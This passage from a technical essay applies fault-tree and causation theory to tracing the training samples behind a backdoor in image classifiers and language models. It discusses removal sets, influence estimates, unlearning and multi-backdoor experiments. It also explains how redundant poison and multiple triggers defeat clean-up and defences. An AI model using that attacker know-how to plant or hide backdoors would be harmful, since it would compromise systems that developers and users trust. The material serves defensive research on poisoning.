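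Delta debugging guarantees that no single element of its answer can be removed, but in the worst case it needs n² + 3n tests, or just over a million for 1,000 suspects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, found that it spends much of its effort retesting subsets and attempting removals that rarely succeed. A newer version that avoids these tests is faster but loses the guarantee about removal. When f is coherent, QuickXplain gives the same guarantee as delta debugging and needs far fewer tests in the worst case. Delta debugging's advantage is that it still gives a usable answer when f is not coherent.

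Reaching a minimal set can take far more tests than getting close to one, as one of Zeller's experiments shows. The program flex crashed on almost any run of 2,121 or more characters. After 494 tests, delta debugging had cut a much longer input to 2,122 characters, one more than necessary. Removing the extra character took more than 10,000 further tests.

The flex crash is a voting gate with k = 2,121. A backdoor that needs a certain number of similar poisoned samples has the same structure, so an investigator could use most of the training budget removing the last few samples. The random seed also affects these tests the most, so it may be better to stop once leaving out a small chunk, such as a tenth of the set, makes the backdoor fail in most runs.

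### Minimal sets and smallest sets

A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example with six penalties of 10, 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1 points, where a person fails with a total of 16 or more. If these are the strengths of six poisoned samples, the minimal sufficient sets are {10, 6} and two versions of {10, 4, 2}, one with each sample of strength 2. None of these sets includes the sample of strength 1.

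The set that deletion finds depends on the order of the list. If the investigator starts with the strongest sample, they can't discard the 10, because the rest add up to only 15. They can discard the 6, because 19 points remain, and the search ends with {10, 4, 2}. If they start with the weakest sample, they discard the 1, both 2s and the 4, which leaves {10, 6}.

Attribution scores may therefore help even when they are too rough to identify the poison. With deletion, the investigator should start with the lowest-scoring suspects. With QuickXplain, the highest-scoring suspects should come first in the list, because the algorithm discards from the end of the list when more than one suspect could be dropped. Junker designed it this way so that an explanation would contain the requirements that mattered most to the user. If the samples' strengths are additive and the scores rank them correctly,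 these orders always give a smallest set.

When samples interact, any rule for ordering removals can miss the smallest set. Zhang and colleagues' running example is an eight-line program that crashes on its last line. Delta debugging removed line 5, which sets a variable to 3, because line 7 sets the same variable again. It could then remove nothing else, since line 7 depends on all the other lines, so it returned seven lines. Lines 5 and 8 appear to be enough to cause the crash, and the algorithm would probably have found them if it had tried removing line 7 first.

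Finding a smallest set is hard for two reasons. The first is the number of tests it can require. Suppose an investigator has reduced 1,000 suspects to a minimal set of 50 and wants to know whether any set of 49 would also work. Suppose also that every set of 50 is sufficient, no set of 48 is, and either exactly one set of 49 is sufficient or none is. Both possibilities are coherent, and they give the same result on every test except a test of that one set. In the worst case, the investigator would have to test every set of 49, and there are more than 10⁸³ of them.

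The other reason applies even to someone who knows the rule behind f and can evaluate it instantly. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of a dominating set, which is a set of points in a network such that every other point is directly connected to at least one of them. It is easy to check whether a set is dominating, and to find one from which no point can be removed. But deciding whether there is a dominating set of a given size is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case. An engineer with a complete fault tree can run into the same problem.

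The distinction matters less if the attacker made all the poisoned samples in the same way. If any 12 of 20 planted files are enough and no 11 are, every minimal sufficient set has 12 files, so any minimal set is also a smallest one. Instead of searching for a minimal set, the investigator could find the number directly by training on ten of the files, then on 15 if ten fail, and so on, which takes about five tests. This works only if the files are interchangeable, which the investigator can check by testing several random sets of 11 and 12.

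### Searching for the smallest set through removal sets

If the samples are not interchangeable, the investigator can use the hitting-set rule to search for the smallest sufficient set indirectly, in a loop:

1. Compute the smallest set H that shares a member with every removal set found so far.
2. Train on C plus H. If the backdoor appears, H is a smallest sufficient set.
3. If it doesn't, all the suspects outside H form a removal set. Reduce this to a minimal removal set, add it to the list and go back to step 1.

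Step 2 is correct because any sufficient set must share a member with every removal set on the list, and H is the smallest set that does. An investigator who stops early therefore still knows that no sufficient set is smaller than H.

With the six strengths above, H starts empty, and training on C alone gives no backdoor. All six samples therefore form a removal set, which might reduce to the 10 alone. H is then {10}, which falls short of 16 points, so the other five samples also form a removal set, which might reduce to {6, 4}. Now H could be {10, 6} or {10, 4}. If it is {10, 6}, the backdoor appears and the search ends. If it is {10, 4}, the total is only 14, and the next removal set is the 6 with both 2s. {10, 6} is then the only pair that shares a member with each of the three removal sets.

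The loop works well here because one strong sample is in every sufficient set. It would be impractical for the 20 interchangeable files, because the investigator would have to find all 167,960 removal sets of nine files before H grew to 12.

### Estimating removal sets without retraining

Most research on small removal sets avoids these searches by estimating the effect of removing each sample and adding up the estimates. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, credit Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) with posing the problem in its current form. Broderick and colleagues looked for the fewest data points that could be dropped to overturn the conclusion of an economics study. In several influential studies, dropping less than 0.5% of the data was enough.

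Yang and colleagues independently posed the problem for text classifiers, where the aim is to flip one prediction. The simpler of their two algorithms uses influence functions to estimate how much removing each training sample would change the predicted probability. It then adds samples to the removal set in order of this estimate until the total estimated change is large enough to flip the prediction.

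The iterative algorithm then tries to shrink this set. It estimates the weights the model would have without those samples, uses them to recalculate each sample's influence, and looks for a smaller subset that would still flip the prediction. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithms on logistic regression, a simple classifier for which influence functions are relatively accurate. Its inputs were either word counts or features from BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. They then removed each set and retrained the model to see if the prediction really flipped. In this selection of their results, the last three columns are percentages of all the test examples:

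| Task and features | Average size, simple | Average size, iterative | Set found | Flipped, simple | Flipped, iterative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movie reviews, word counts | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Tweets, word counts | 345 | 177 | 99% | 98% | 91% |
| Emotions, BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Tweets, BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 73% | 68% |

On movie reviews, the iterative algorithm cut the average set size by more than a third without any loss. On tweets with BERT features, both algorithms found a set for 90% of the examples, but retraining flipped only 73% of the predictions with the simpler algorithm's larger sets and 68% with the iterative algorithm's smaller ones.

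Sets trimmed by estimate are fragile because trimming stops when the prediction should only just flip, so a small error in the estimate can make the set fail. The simpler algorithm's sets probably work more often because influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing samples, which makes the sets larger than necessary. An investigator who can retrain only a few times might do better to keep the larger set, or to add samples to the smaller one until retraining confirms it.

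Relabelling samples instead of removing them has the same weakness. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, used similar estimates to find small sets of training samples to relabel. Retraining confirmed between 51% and 87% of the sets, depending on the task.

They also ran an experiment that resembles poisoning. They gave 40% of the people in a loan dataset an arbitrary "tag X", then relabelled 90% of the creditworthy people who had the tag as defaulters. When the trained model wrongly rejected someone with tag X, an average of 60% of the samples in the relabelling set were corrupted, compared with 23% for wrongly classified people without the tag. The sets for tagged people did point towards the corrupted data, but on average 40% of their samples were uncorrupted.

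### Why individual effects don't add up

Poisoned samples fit poorly with the assumption that the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects. In the example of the 20 planted files, removing any one file leaves f unchanged, yet removing nine prevents the backdoor. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that if effects did add up, the most influential set of a given size would be easy to find, because it would consist of the samples with the highest individual scores.

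Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that choosing samples by their individual effects can fail even in linear regression, and even when those effects are exact. One cause is what they call amplification. Suppose the data contain c identical copies of a sample. Then

effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

where h is the sample's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the model's prediction for the sample depends on the sample's own label. With ten copies and h = 0.09, the ratio is 91. Removing one copy does little because the other nine still hold the model in place, so each copy looks unimportant. An attacker who plants near-identical samples creates exactly this situation.

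The opposite problem is cancellation, where removing two samples together has less effect than removing only one of them. Both may have high individual scores, so a method that takes the top two would choose them and do worse than if it had stopped at one.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* examines a remedy that removes the sample with the highest score, recalculates all the scores and repeats. Once a few copies are gone, the scores of the remaining copies rise. The method helped in linear regression, on real datasets and on small neural networks, but it takes more computation and only partly solves the problem. If the copies start with low enough scores, the method may remove many other samples before it reaches the first copy.

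Datamodels, by Ilyas and colleagues (2022), learn the effects of groups of training samples from actual training runs. According to Yang and colleagues, the method trains a model many times on different subsets of the data, then fits a second model that predicts the first model's output from the list of samples included. The second model can estimate a prediction's "data support", the smallest set of training samples whose removal would flip the prediction. Like Vesely and Narum's fault tree method, this method needs a great many trials.

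*STRIDE* (2026) tries to get the same information without retraining. It keeps the original model fixed and, for each subset of the data, learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that makes it imitate a model trained on that subset. Part of the training objective encourages the subsets' effects to add up, because the method needs additive effects to work out each sample's contribution. Additivity is a reasonable approximation for many behaviours, but not for a backdoor with a threshold.

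Most of these results come from simple models. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for small sets of training labels that would change a neural network's prediction. It left four influence-function methods out of the comparison because none could finish the calculation.

### Proving that no smaller set exists

Finding a removal set of 110 samples shows that 110 are enough, but the search may have missed a set of 20. Ruling that out requires a lower bound on the size of the smallest set. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate one for linear regression. For each number k, their algorithm computes an upper limit on how far removing any k samples could shift the result. If that limit is too small to change a study's conclusion, removing k samples cannot change it. The limit holds for any dataset, although it can be much higher than the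 true maximum.

They applied the algorithm to 14 regressions from published economics papers and compared it with the best sets that earlier search methods could find:

| Study | Data points | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of growth figures in democracies and dictatorships | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Effects of cash transfers, one regression | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
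| Effects of cash transfers, another regression | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Effects of health insurance, one regression | 23,361 | 257 | 77 |

In the first cash-transfer regression, the two numbers match, so the smallest removal set has exactly five data points. In the growth study, the smallest set could have anywhere from 29 to 110 points. Rubinstein and Hopkins also constructed a dataset in which removing a few points reverses the result, but the usual search methods find only much larger sets. A wide gap may therefore come from the search rather than the proof.

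These bounds may be least informative for poisoned data. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) calls it an open question whether one version of the algorithm still gives tight bounds when a regression is not robust. A regression that depends on a single planted sample, as in Peinemann and colleagues' attack, is an extreme example.

One way to get a lower bound for neural networks is to change how the model is trained. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into many groups, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a group based only on the sample's content, so removing one sample doesn't move any others, and each sample affects only one model.

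Suppose 141 of 250 voters give a triggered picture the attacker's label and the other 109 give it the correct one. Removing 15 samples can change at most 15 votes. Even if all 15 switch to the correct label, the attacker's label still wins by 126 to 124, so the smallest set whose removal flips this prediction has at least 16 samples. We can prove this without searching for the set or knowing which samples are poisoned.

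The same argument extends from one picture to the attack success rate. If the attacker's label leads by at least 32 votes on 90% of the triggered test pictures, removing any 15 samples leaves the success rate at 90% or more. If t is 90%, every removal set therefore has at least 16 samples.

The proof holds only for the ensemble. In an ordinary model, every sample can influence all the weights, so its effect isn't limited to one vote in 250. Training an ensemble on the same data afterwards wouldn't help the investigator, because the ensemble might not have the backdoor. If the attacker planted 20 files, at least 230 of the 250 voters would be trained on none of them.

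For an ordinary model, the investigator can get a weaker lower bound from sufficient sets that don't overlap, because a removal set must contain at least one sample from each. If an investigator split 5,000 poisoned pictures into 50 groups of 100 and found that each group produced the backdoor by itself, every removal set would need at least 50 pictures. This takes 50 tests and assumes that f is coherent. The method helps only when the attacker planted far more poison than necessary. If the attacker planted 20 files and any 12 are enough, two sufficient sets must overlap, so the bound is one file when the true minimum is nine.

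## When many different sets would each be enough

Ruijters and Stoelinga write the top event of a fault tree as its minimal cut sets joined by OR. The system fails exactly when every event in at least one minimal cut set happens, so each set is a separate way to fail. Component failures are rare, so when a real machine breaks down, usually only one minimal cut set has occurred, and that set explains the breakdown. An attacker who plants more poison than necessary makes many sets occur together. Each set would have been enough without the others, so there is no reason to call any one of them the cause.

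### Five hundred interchangeable samples

Suppose an attacker plants 500 samples made to one recipe, and that any 250 of them produce the backdoor while 249 do not. (The 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, where the true threshold may be lower.) There are then

500! / (250! × 250!) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴⁹

minimal sufficient sets. Each sample belongs to exactly half of them, and f treats them all alike.

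An investigator who searches for a minimal set will still find one, but which one depends on the order of the list. Someone who deletes samples starting from the top discards samples 1 to 250 and keeps 251 to 500. A colleague who starts from the bottom keeps 1 to 250. Both answers are correct and pass every test, but they have no samples in common.

Deleting either answer from the training data leaves the other, which is still enough to create the backdoor. To prevent the backdoor, the investigator has to delete 251 samples, leaving 249. The choice of which 251 to delete is just as arbitrary, since there are again about 10¹⁴⁹ possibilities. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their removal sets for single predictions, since several different sets may each be enough to flip the prediction.

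If the attacker had planted exactly 250 samples, they would form an AND gate with only one minimal sufficient set, and removing any one of them would prevent the backdoor. The table shows how quickly this changes as the attacker adds extra samples.

| Samples planted (250 needed) | Minimal sufficient sets | Samples to remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1 | 1 |
| 251 | 251 | 2 |
| 300 | about 3 × 10⁵⁷ | 51 |
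| 500 | about 10¹⁴⁹ | 251 |

If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned samples and the training set contains exactly 250, removing any one of them disables it, but with 251, no single removal does. Real backdoors don't have such a sharp threshold, because success rates rise gradually and vary between seeds. But if an attacker plants well over the necessary number, no single sample will be necessary.

### How redundancy hides causes

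The earlier example with four samples, in which {a, b} and {c, d} are each enough, shows what this does to attribution. A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one sample:

f(P) − f(P \ {x})

Removing a leaves {c, d}, so f stays at 1 and the score is 0. Removing b, c or d alone also gives a score of 0. A clean sample unrelated to the backdoor gets the same score, so someone who tests only single removals would conclude that none of the four matters, although the backdoor would not exist without them. The investigator can see their role only by removing two samples at a time.

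Machine learning researchers define memorisation with a leave-one-out comparison. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model has memorised an example if it is much more likely to get that example right when the example was in its training data. This tends to be true of unusual examples but not of those that resemble many others, because the model can learn them from the rest. A poisoned picture that shares its trigger and label with 499 others therefore gets a low score, since the model can learn to link the trigger to the label from the other 499.

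Schoepf and colleagues measure this with a consistency score. An example's score is the average accuracy, on that example, of models trained on random subsets that exclude it. For poisoned samples, an investigator could use the score to estimate k. If models trained on 100 of the other poisoned samples rarely give the attacker's label and models trained on 300 usually do, k is somewhere between 100 and 300.

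Leaving out a sample can also have little effect because the sample was weak. Shan and colleagues had to distinguish this from redundancy when their tracing method missed some of the images in the eyeglasses attack. The dataset has 762 training images, a tenth of them poisoned, so a recall of 97.1% means the method missed about two. Leaving those out weakened the attack by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of random ones. Redundancy can't explain the difference, because leaving out any two interchangeable images would have had the same effect.

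Shan and colleagues conclude that the missed images contributed little, perhaps because photographs of real glasses make a less precise trigger than a digital stamp. Another of their experiments supports this. In attacks that alter pictures almost invisibly, allowing larger alterations made the attack more successful, and the method's recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%. An investigator can use the comparison with a random group of the same size. If both groups have almost no effect, the likely reason is redundancy. If only the group in question has almost no effect, its samples are probably weak.

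### Removing only part of the poison

Experiments that remove only some of the poisoned samples indicate how redundant ordinary poison is. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study a developer who discovers that someone has tampered with the training data but can identify only some of the altered samples. In one experiment, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 by whitening about three pixels in a corner of each image and changing its label. They then removed a random 10% of the poisoned images and retrained, repeating this in steps of 10% up to 100%, with three seeds for each percentage.

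Retraining did not help when the developer had identified less than 80% of the poison. At 70%, therefore, the 150 randomly chosen images that remained sustained the backdoor as well as all 500 had. If k is at most 150, the smallest removal set has at least 351 images, which makes this attack more redundant than the idealised one. Goel and colleagues report similar trends when only 100 images were poisoned. If 30 of those were enough, as the same percentages would imply, at least 470 of the original 500 were unnecessary.

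For a simple trigger, a subset of less than a third of the poisoned data produced the same behaviour as the whole. This is in tension with Shan and colleagues' remark that a subset is unlikely to do so, though the remark may be true of a handful of samples or of a delicate attack.

Mislabelling without a trigger behaved quite differently. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, so that the model confused the two. Each additional batch of identified images improved the retrained model. Schoepf and colleagues explain the contrast by how much the corrupted samples have in common. A few samples with the same trigger are enough to teach the model a pattern that it then applies to every triggered picture. Random wrong labels share no pattern, so each does separate damage that is undone by removing it. Swapped cat and dog labels fall between these two cases.

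Privacy researchers treat retraining without the unwanted data as the standard that faster methods should match, because a deletion request lists everything to be removed. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* argues that this standard fails when the list is incomplete, and *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the point. If the list misses some poisoned samples, a developer can retrain perfectly and still get a backdoored model.

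Selective Synaptic Dampening, one of the methods Goel and colleagues tested, did much better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the identified poison than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poison, or 50 images, had been identified. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. It also did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs.

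The 500 images can substitute for one another in the training data, but they seem to have taught the model one association, stored in a small number of weights. In the poisoned model, a few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the poison as to the remaining data, while no weight in the cat-and-dog model reached 200. Any 50 of the images are enough to find those few weights. Shrinking the weights works because it disables every sufficient set at once, whereas deleting 50 images would leave other sufficient sets intact.

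Later methods try to keep this advantage without losing as much accuracy. Potion (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) dampens more and more weights until the model no longer gives the attacker's label on the known poison. REM adds neurons to the network, steers what the model learns from undiscovered poison into them, and then removes them. It performed well across attacks and mislabelling with 10% to 100% of the corrupted data identified. These methods repair the model but leave the unidentified poison in the dataset, where it can backdoor the next model trained on that data.

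*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that uses influence functions to find the training samples responsible for an attack, starting from as little as one input on which the attack succeeded. Retraining without those samples eliminated several kinds of attack on several datasets. By the arithmetic above, retraining works even if tracing misses some poisoned samples, as long as fewer than k remain.

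Even a complete list of the poisoned samples may not be enough to remove the backdoor if the developer uses an unlearning method instead of retraining the model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method all of the poisoned samples, but none undid every type of attack they tried. An investigator who unlearns some of the suspected samples and still sees the backdoor could therefore wrongly conclude that the remaining samples are enough to cause it, when in fact the unlearning method failed.

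### Several triggers or attackers

A dataset that anyone can contribute to may contain poisoned samples from more than one attacker. If their triggers are different, each backdoor is a separate top event with its own structure function, and an investigation of one can miss the others. For example, removing every sample behind a yellow-square trigger does not remove a second attacker's grey-stripe backdoor.

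Alex and colleagues ran seven attacks at once, each with a different target label, and found that standard defences worked poorly. Averaged over the other defences they tested, the attacks still succeeded 64% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 84% on the traffic signs. One defence, Neural Cleanse, finds the smallest trigger that would make the model assign a given label to every picture, and flags labels for which that trigger is unusually small. When attackers have targeted many labels, small triggers are common, so none stands out.

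The BaDLoss defence tracks how the model's error on each training image changes during training and compares that pattern with those of 250 images known to be clean. It then discards the 40% of images that behave least like the clean ones. This cut the average attack success rate to 8% and 10% on the two datasets. The attackers had poisoned only about a tenth of the data, so the removed set, though useful, was far from minimal.

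Two attacks can also cause the same misclassification. Shan and colleagues trained models with two triggers for the same label, then put both triggers in a single picture. If either trigger is enough on its own, the poison behind each is a sufficient cause of the misclassification, like {a, b} and {c, d} on a larger scale. Their method traced the poison from both attacks with more than 98.4% precision and recall, but grouped it together because both attacks pushed the model towards the same label. The combined group correctly identifies what caused the misclassification but doesn't show that there were two attacks.

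The size of the smallest removal set depends on how the poison is arranged as well as how much there is. Suppose each of the two triggers depends on its own 250 samples and needs all of them. There are 500 planted samples, as in the idealised case, and the picture with both triggers is misclassified if either group is complete. But there are now only two minimal sufficient sets, so removing one sample from each group is enough, whereas the interchangeable samples needed 251 removals. An investigator who knows that the attackers planted 500 samples, and has found two separate sets of 250 that are each sufficient, still can't tell whether the smallest removal set has two members or 251.

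Language models can carry several backdoors too, and repairing one may affect the rest. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, using about 500 poisoned samples per backdoor. Depending on the trigger, a model would switch to French or German, take a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or continue with a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger, using text in which the trigger had no effect.

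In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other types, and training on clean text alone suppressed nothing. Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant a backdoor of their own and remove it, in the hope of suppressing unknown ones too. After such a repair, however, the absence of a suspected second backdoor is poor evidence that it was never there, and any samples behind it are still in the training data.

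### What to report instead of one set

When the samples are interchangeable, the investigator can describe every minimal sufficient set at once as "any 250 of these 500". Large voting gates in fault trees also produce many minimal cut sets, and Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a solution by Xiang and colleagues called a Minimal Cut Vote, a single term that stands for any k of N events. Reporting "any 250 of these 500" is far more informative than listing one set of 250, and it shows that the smallest removal set has 251 samples.

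If the samples are not interchangeable, one useful list contains the samples that are in every minimal sufficient set. By the hitting-set rule, removing any one of these samples prevents the backdoor, so finding them takes one test per suspect. If the samples were interchangeable and 250 were needed, the list would contain all of them when exactly 250 were planted and would be empty when more were planted.

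The other list contains the samples that are in at least one minimal sufficient set. A sample x belongs on it if adding x makes some insufficient set S sufficient. If f is coherent, S with x then contains a minimal sufficient set, which must include x because otherwise S would already be sufficient. Every member of every minimal set the investigator finds therefore belongs on this list. In the idealised case, the two searches from opposite ends of the suspect list would cover all 500 samples. Proving that a sample does not belong is much harder because it requires ruling out every possible S.

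Engineers go further and rank components with importance measures. Birnbaum's measure starts from the same idea as the second list. A component is critical in a given state of the system if changing that component alone changes whether the system fails, and its importance is the fraction of all states in which it is critical. For a training sample x among n suspects,

Birnbaum importance of x = (number of sets S without x for which f(S) = 0 and f(S ∪ {x}) = 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

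With the four samples, a is critical when b is present and c and d are not both present. This holds in three of the eight combinations of b, c and d, so the importance of a is 3/8. Its leave-one-out score was 0 because that score is based only on the combination where b, c and d are all present.

The Fussell-Vesely measure, as Ruijters and Stoelinga give it, is the probability that a component has failed, given that the system has. It requires a probability for each event, so the table assumes that each sample is independently present with probability one half, which gives every subset equal weight. The strong and weak samples are from the earlier example, in which one strong sample or four weak ones together are enough.

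| Sample | Leave-one-out | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of 250, all needed | 1 | about 10⁻⁷⁵ | 1 |
| One of 500, any 250 enough | 0 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| a, where {a, b} or {c, d} is enough | 0 | 0.375 | 0.714 |
| The strong sample | 0 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| One of the four weak samples | 0 | 0.063 | 0.529 |
| A clean sample with no effect | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Birnbaum's measure separates the strong sample from the weak ones and gives a useless sample exactly 0. But it gives each of the 250 indispensable samples a value of only 1/2²⁴⁹, because each is critical only when the other 249 are all present. The measure suits a designer who doesn't know which components will fail. An investigator knows that every suspect was in the training data, so the leave-one-out score of 1 describes the indispensable samples better. It seems sensible to report both measures, since they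 fail in opposite cases.

The Fussell-Vesely measure is less helpful here. It is 0.517 for a redundant poisoned sample and 0.5 for an irrelevant one. If we set every sample's probability of being present to 1, to match what happened, this form of the measure is 1 for every sample.

Estimating Birnbaum importance also takes many training runs. The investigator would train on random halves of the suspects and compare how often the backdoor appears with and without x. For one of the 500 samples, the difference is 3.6 percentage points, and it takes about 3,000 runs to distinguish that from zero with reasonable confidence. The same runs can be used for every sample, but 3,000 is still beyond most budgets.

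Scoring pairs of samples can reveal more than scoring single samples. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a joint importance measure by Hong and Lie, which gives more weight to pairs that appear together in many cut sets. One way to calculate such a score is to take f with both samples, subtract f with each one alone, add f with neither, and average over all combinations of the other samples. The result is 3/4 for a and b, and −1/4 for a and c. The score is positive for samples that work together and negative for substitutes, so on a short list of suspects the signs would show which samples belong to the same route.

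### Overdetermination in philosophy and law

Philosophers and lawyers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one sufficient cause was present. Under the usual test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. When an outcome is overdetermined, none of the sufficient causes passes this test. For training samples, the test is the leave-one-out score.

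In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), John Mackie considered a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down without flammable material nearby, and other things could have started a fire. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. This definition almost exactly describes a member of a minimal cut set when other minimal cut sets exist, so each of the 500 samples is an INUS condition of the backdoor.

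For a factor to be the cause on a particular occasion, Mackie required that it be an INUS condition and that no sufficient condition without it was present at the time. In the fire example, the second requirement means nothing else was about to burn the house down. None of the 500 samples meets this requirement, because the other 499 contain many sufficient sets. On Mackie's full analysis, therefore, no individual sample caused the backdoor.

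Courts have declined to accept that conclusion about people. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire started by a railway merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire might have done the same damage alone. The state supreme court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material element in the damage.

Richard Wright gave such decisions a general basis in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. In one of Wright's examples, seven factories each release one unit of pollution into a river, and five units are enough to do the harm. Each factory is a cause because it is a necessary element of a set of five, even though the harm would have happened without it. This is a 5/7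 voting gate, and by the same reasoning each of the 500 samples is a cause. Since all the suspects were in the training data, the samples that pass the NESS test are exactly those in at least one minimal sufficient set.

NESS gives only a yes or a no, so it treats the 500 redundant samples just like the 250 indispensable ones. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a scale in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question, and call that number m. The factor's degree of responsibility is

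1 / (m + 1)

If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the others could change the result by switching, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters has a responsibility of 1.

For the 500 samples, the investigator would have to delete 250 before the backdoor depended on any one of those left, so each sample has a responsibility of 1/251. If only 250 had been planted, each would have a responsibility of 1. For a, b, c and d, the responsibility is 1/2. If f is coherent, m + 1 is the size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains the sample, so an investigator who already has the removal sets can calculate the responsibilities from them. However, responsibility does not reflect a sample's strength. The strong sample and each of the four weak ones have a responsibility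 of 1/2, because every minimal removal set consists of the strong sample and one weak one.

These numbers don't add up to 1, as shares of a whole would. The 500 responsibilities of 1/251 add up to almost 2, and the 250 responsibilities of 1 add up to 250.

Someone might object that 1/251 badly understates what the attacker did. The attacker planted all 500 samples on purpose, and probably planted the extra 250 so that the backdoor would survive a partial clean-up. Yet each extra sample lowers the figure, which makes a more thorough attacker look less responsible. Each sample has a responsibility of 1 if the attacker plants 250, 1/2 if they plant 251, and 1/251 if they plant 500.

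The figure of 1/251 is the responsibility of a single sample, so it doesn't understate the attacker's guilt. To assess the attacker, the basic event should be the attacker's decision to poison the data. Without that decision, neither the 500 poisoned samples nor the backdoor would exist, so the attacker's responsibility is 1 however many more samples there were than the backdoor needed.

The reply is not enough when two attackers independently plant 250 samples each, because neither was necessary and each gets a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern separately define blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they believed when they acted. An attacker who thought nobody else was poisoning the data expected the backdoor to depend entirely on them, and so has a blame of 1. An attacker who knew about the other has a blame of 1/2, which is hard to accept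 for someone who joined in knowingly. Neither measure accounts for intent, which a court would have to consider separately.

The choice of basic event can decide whether someone counts as a cause. Suppose one attacker plants 450 samples and another plants 50. If each sample is a basic event, each of the 50 is necessary to some sufficient set of 250, so each is a cause under NESS. If each attacker's whole contribution is a single event, the second attacker's is never necessary to a sufficient set, because the first attacker's 450 are enough alone and the 50 are not. An investigator who reports that the second attacker's samples "contributed to the backdoor" is treating each sample as an event, and should add that deleting all 50 would not have prevented the backdoor.

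## When the poisoned samples share a source

Engineers usually calculate the probability of a minimal cut set by multiplying the probabilities of its members, which is correct only if the members fail independently. Poisoned samples tend to arrive together, because one attacker wrote them all or they came from the same website, vendor, template or labelling tool. In the example from Chakarov and colleagues, one faulty script mislabelled all five cars, so the five labels should not be treated as independent errors.

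### Common-cause failures

Stamatelatos and colleagues define common-cause failures as two or more component failures that happen at the same time, or close together, because of a single cause. Their examples include valves installed backwards and never tested, and vibration that damages several parts. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that one manufacturing defect could disable both a part and its spare if they come from the same manufacturer. As an extreme case, they describe an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying the two input probabilities gives 0.01, but the gate fires with a probability of 0.1.

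To include a common cause in a fault tree, engineers add it as a new basic event and join it by OR to each failure it can produce. Suppose a backdoor needs two samples, a and b, and one attacker might supply both. Let c be the event that the attacker does so, and let a′ and b′ be the events that each sample arrives in some other way. Then

Top event = (a′ ∨ c) ∧ (b′ ∨ c) = c ∨ (a′ ∧ b′)

Without c, the only minimal cut set was {a, b}, which has order 2. There are now two, {c} and {a′, b′}, and {c} has order 1.

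Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that no algorithm can find common causes from the fault tree alone, because these causes depend on facts outside the tree. Experts instead look through the cut sets for components that share a weakness. An investigator can do the same with a minimal sufficient set by checking whether its samples share an uploader, a date, a web address or a template. If a contributor who supplied 1% of the files supplied all 12 in the set, coincidence is a very poor explanation, because the probability that 12 randomly chosen files would all be theirs is 10⁻²⁴. A shared template is weaker evidence if the investigator found the suspects by searching for similar text, because that search favours files that look alike.

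### The beta-factor model

According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the beta-factor model is the most common way to quantify common-cause failures. In this model, β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all similar components. If each component fails with probability p, the common cause has probability βp, and each component fails separately with probability (1 − β)p.

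Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two samples has a 0.01 probability of being in the training data and that β is 0.1.

- If the samples were independent, both would be present with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
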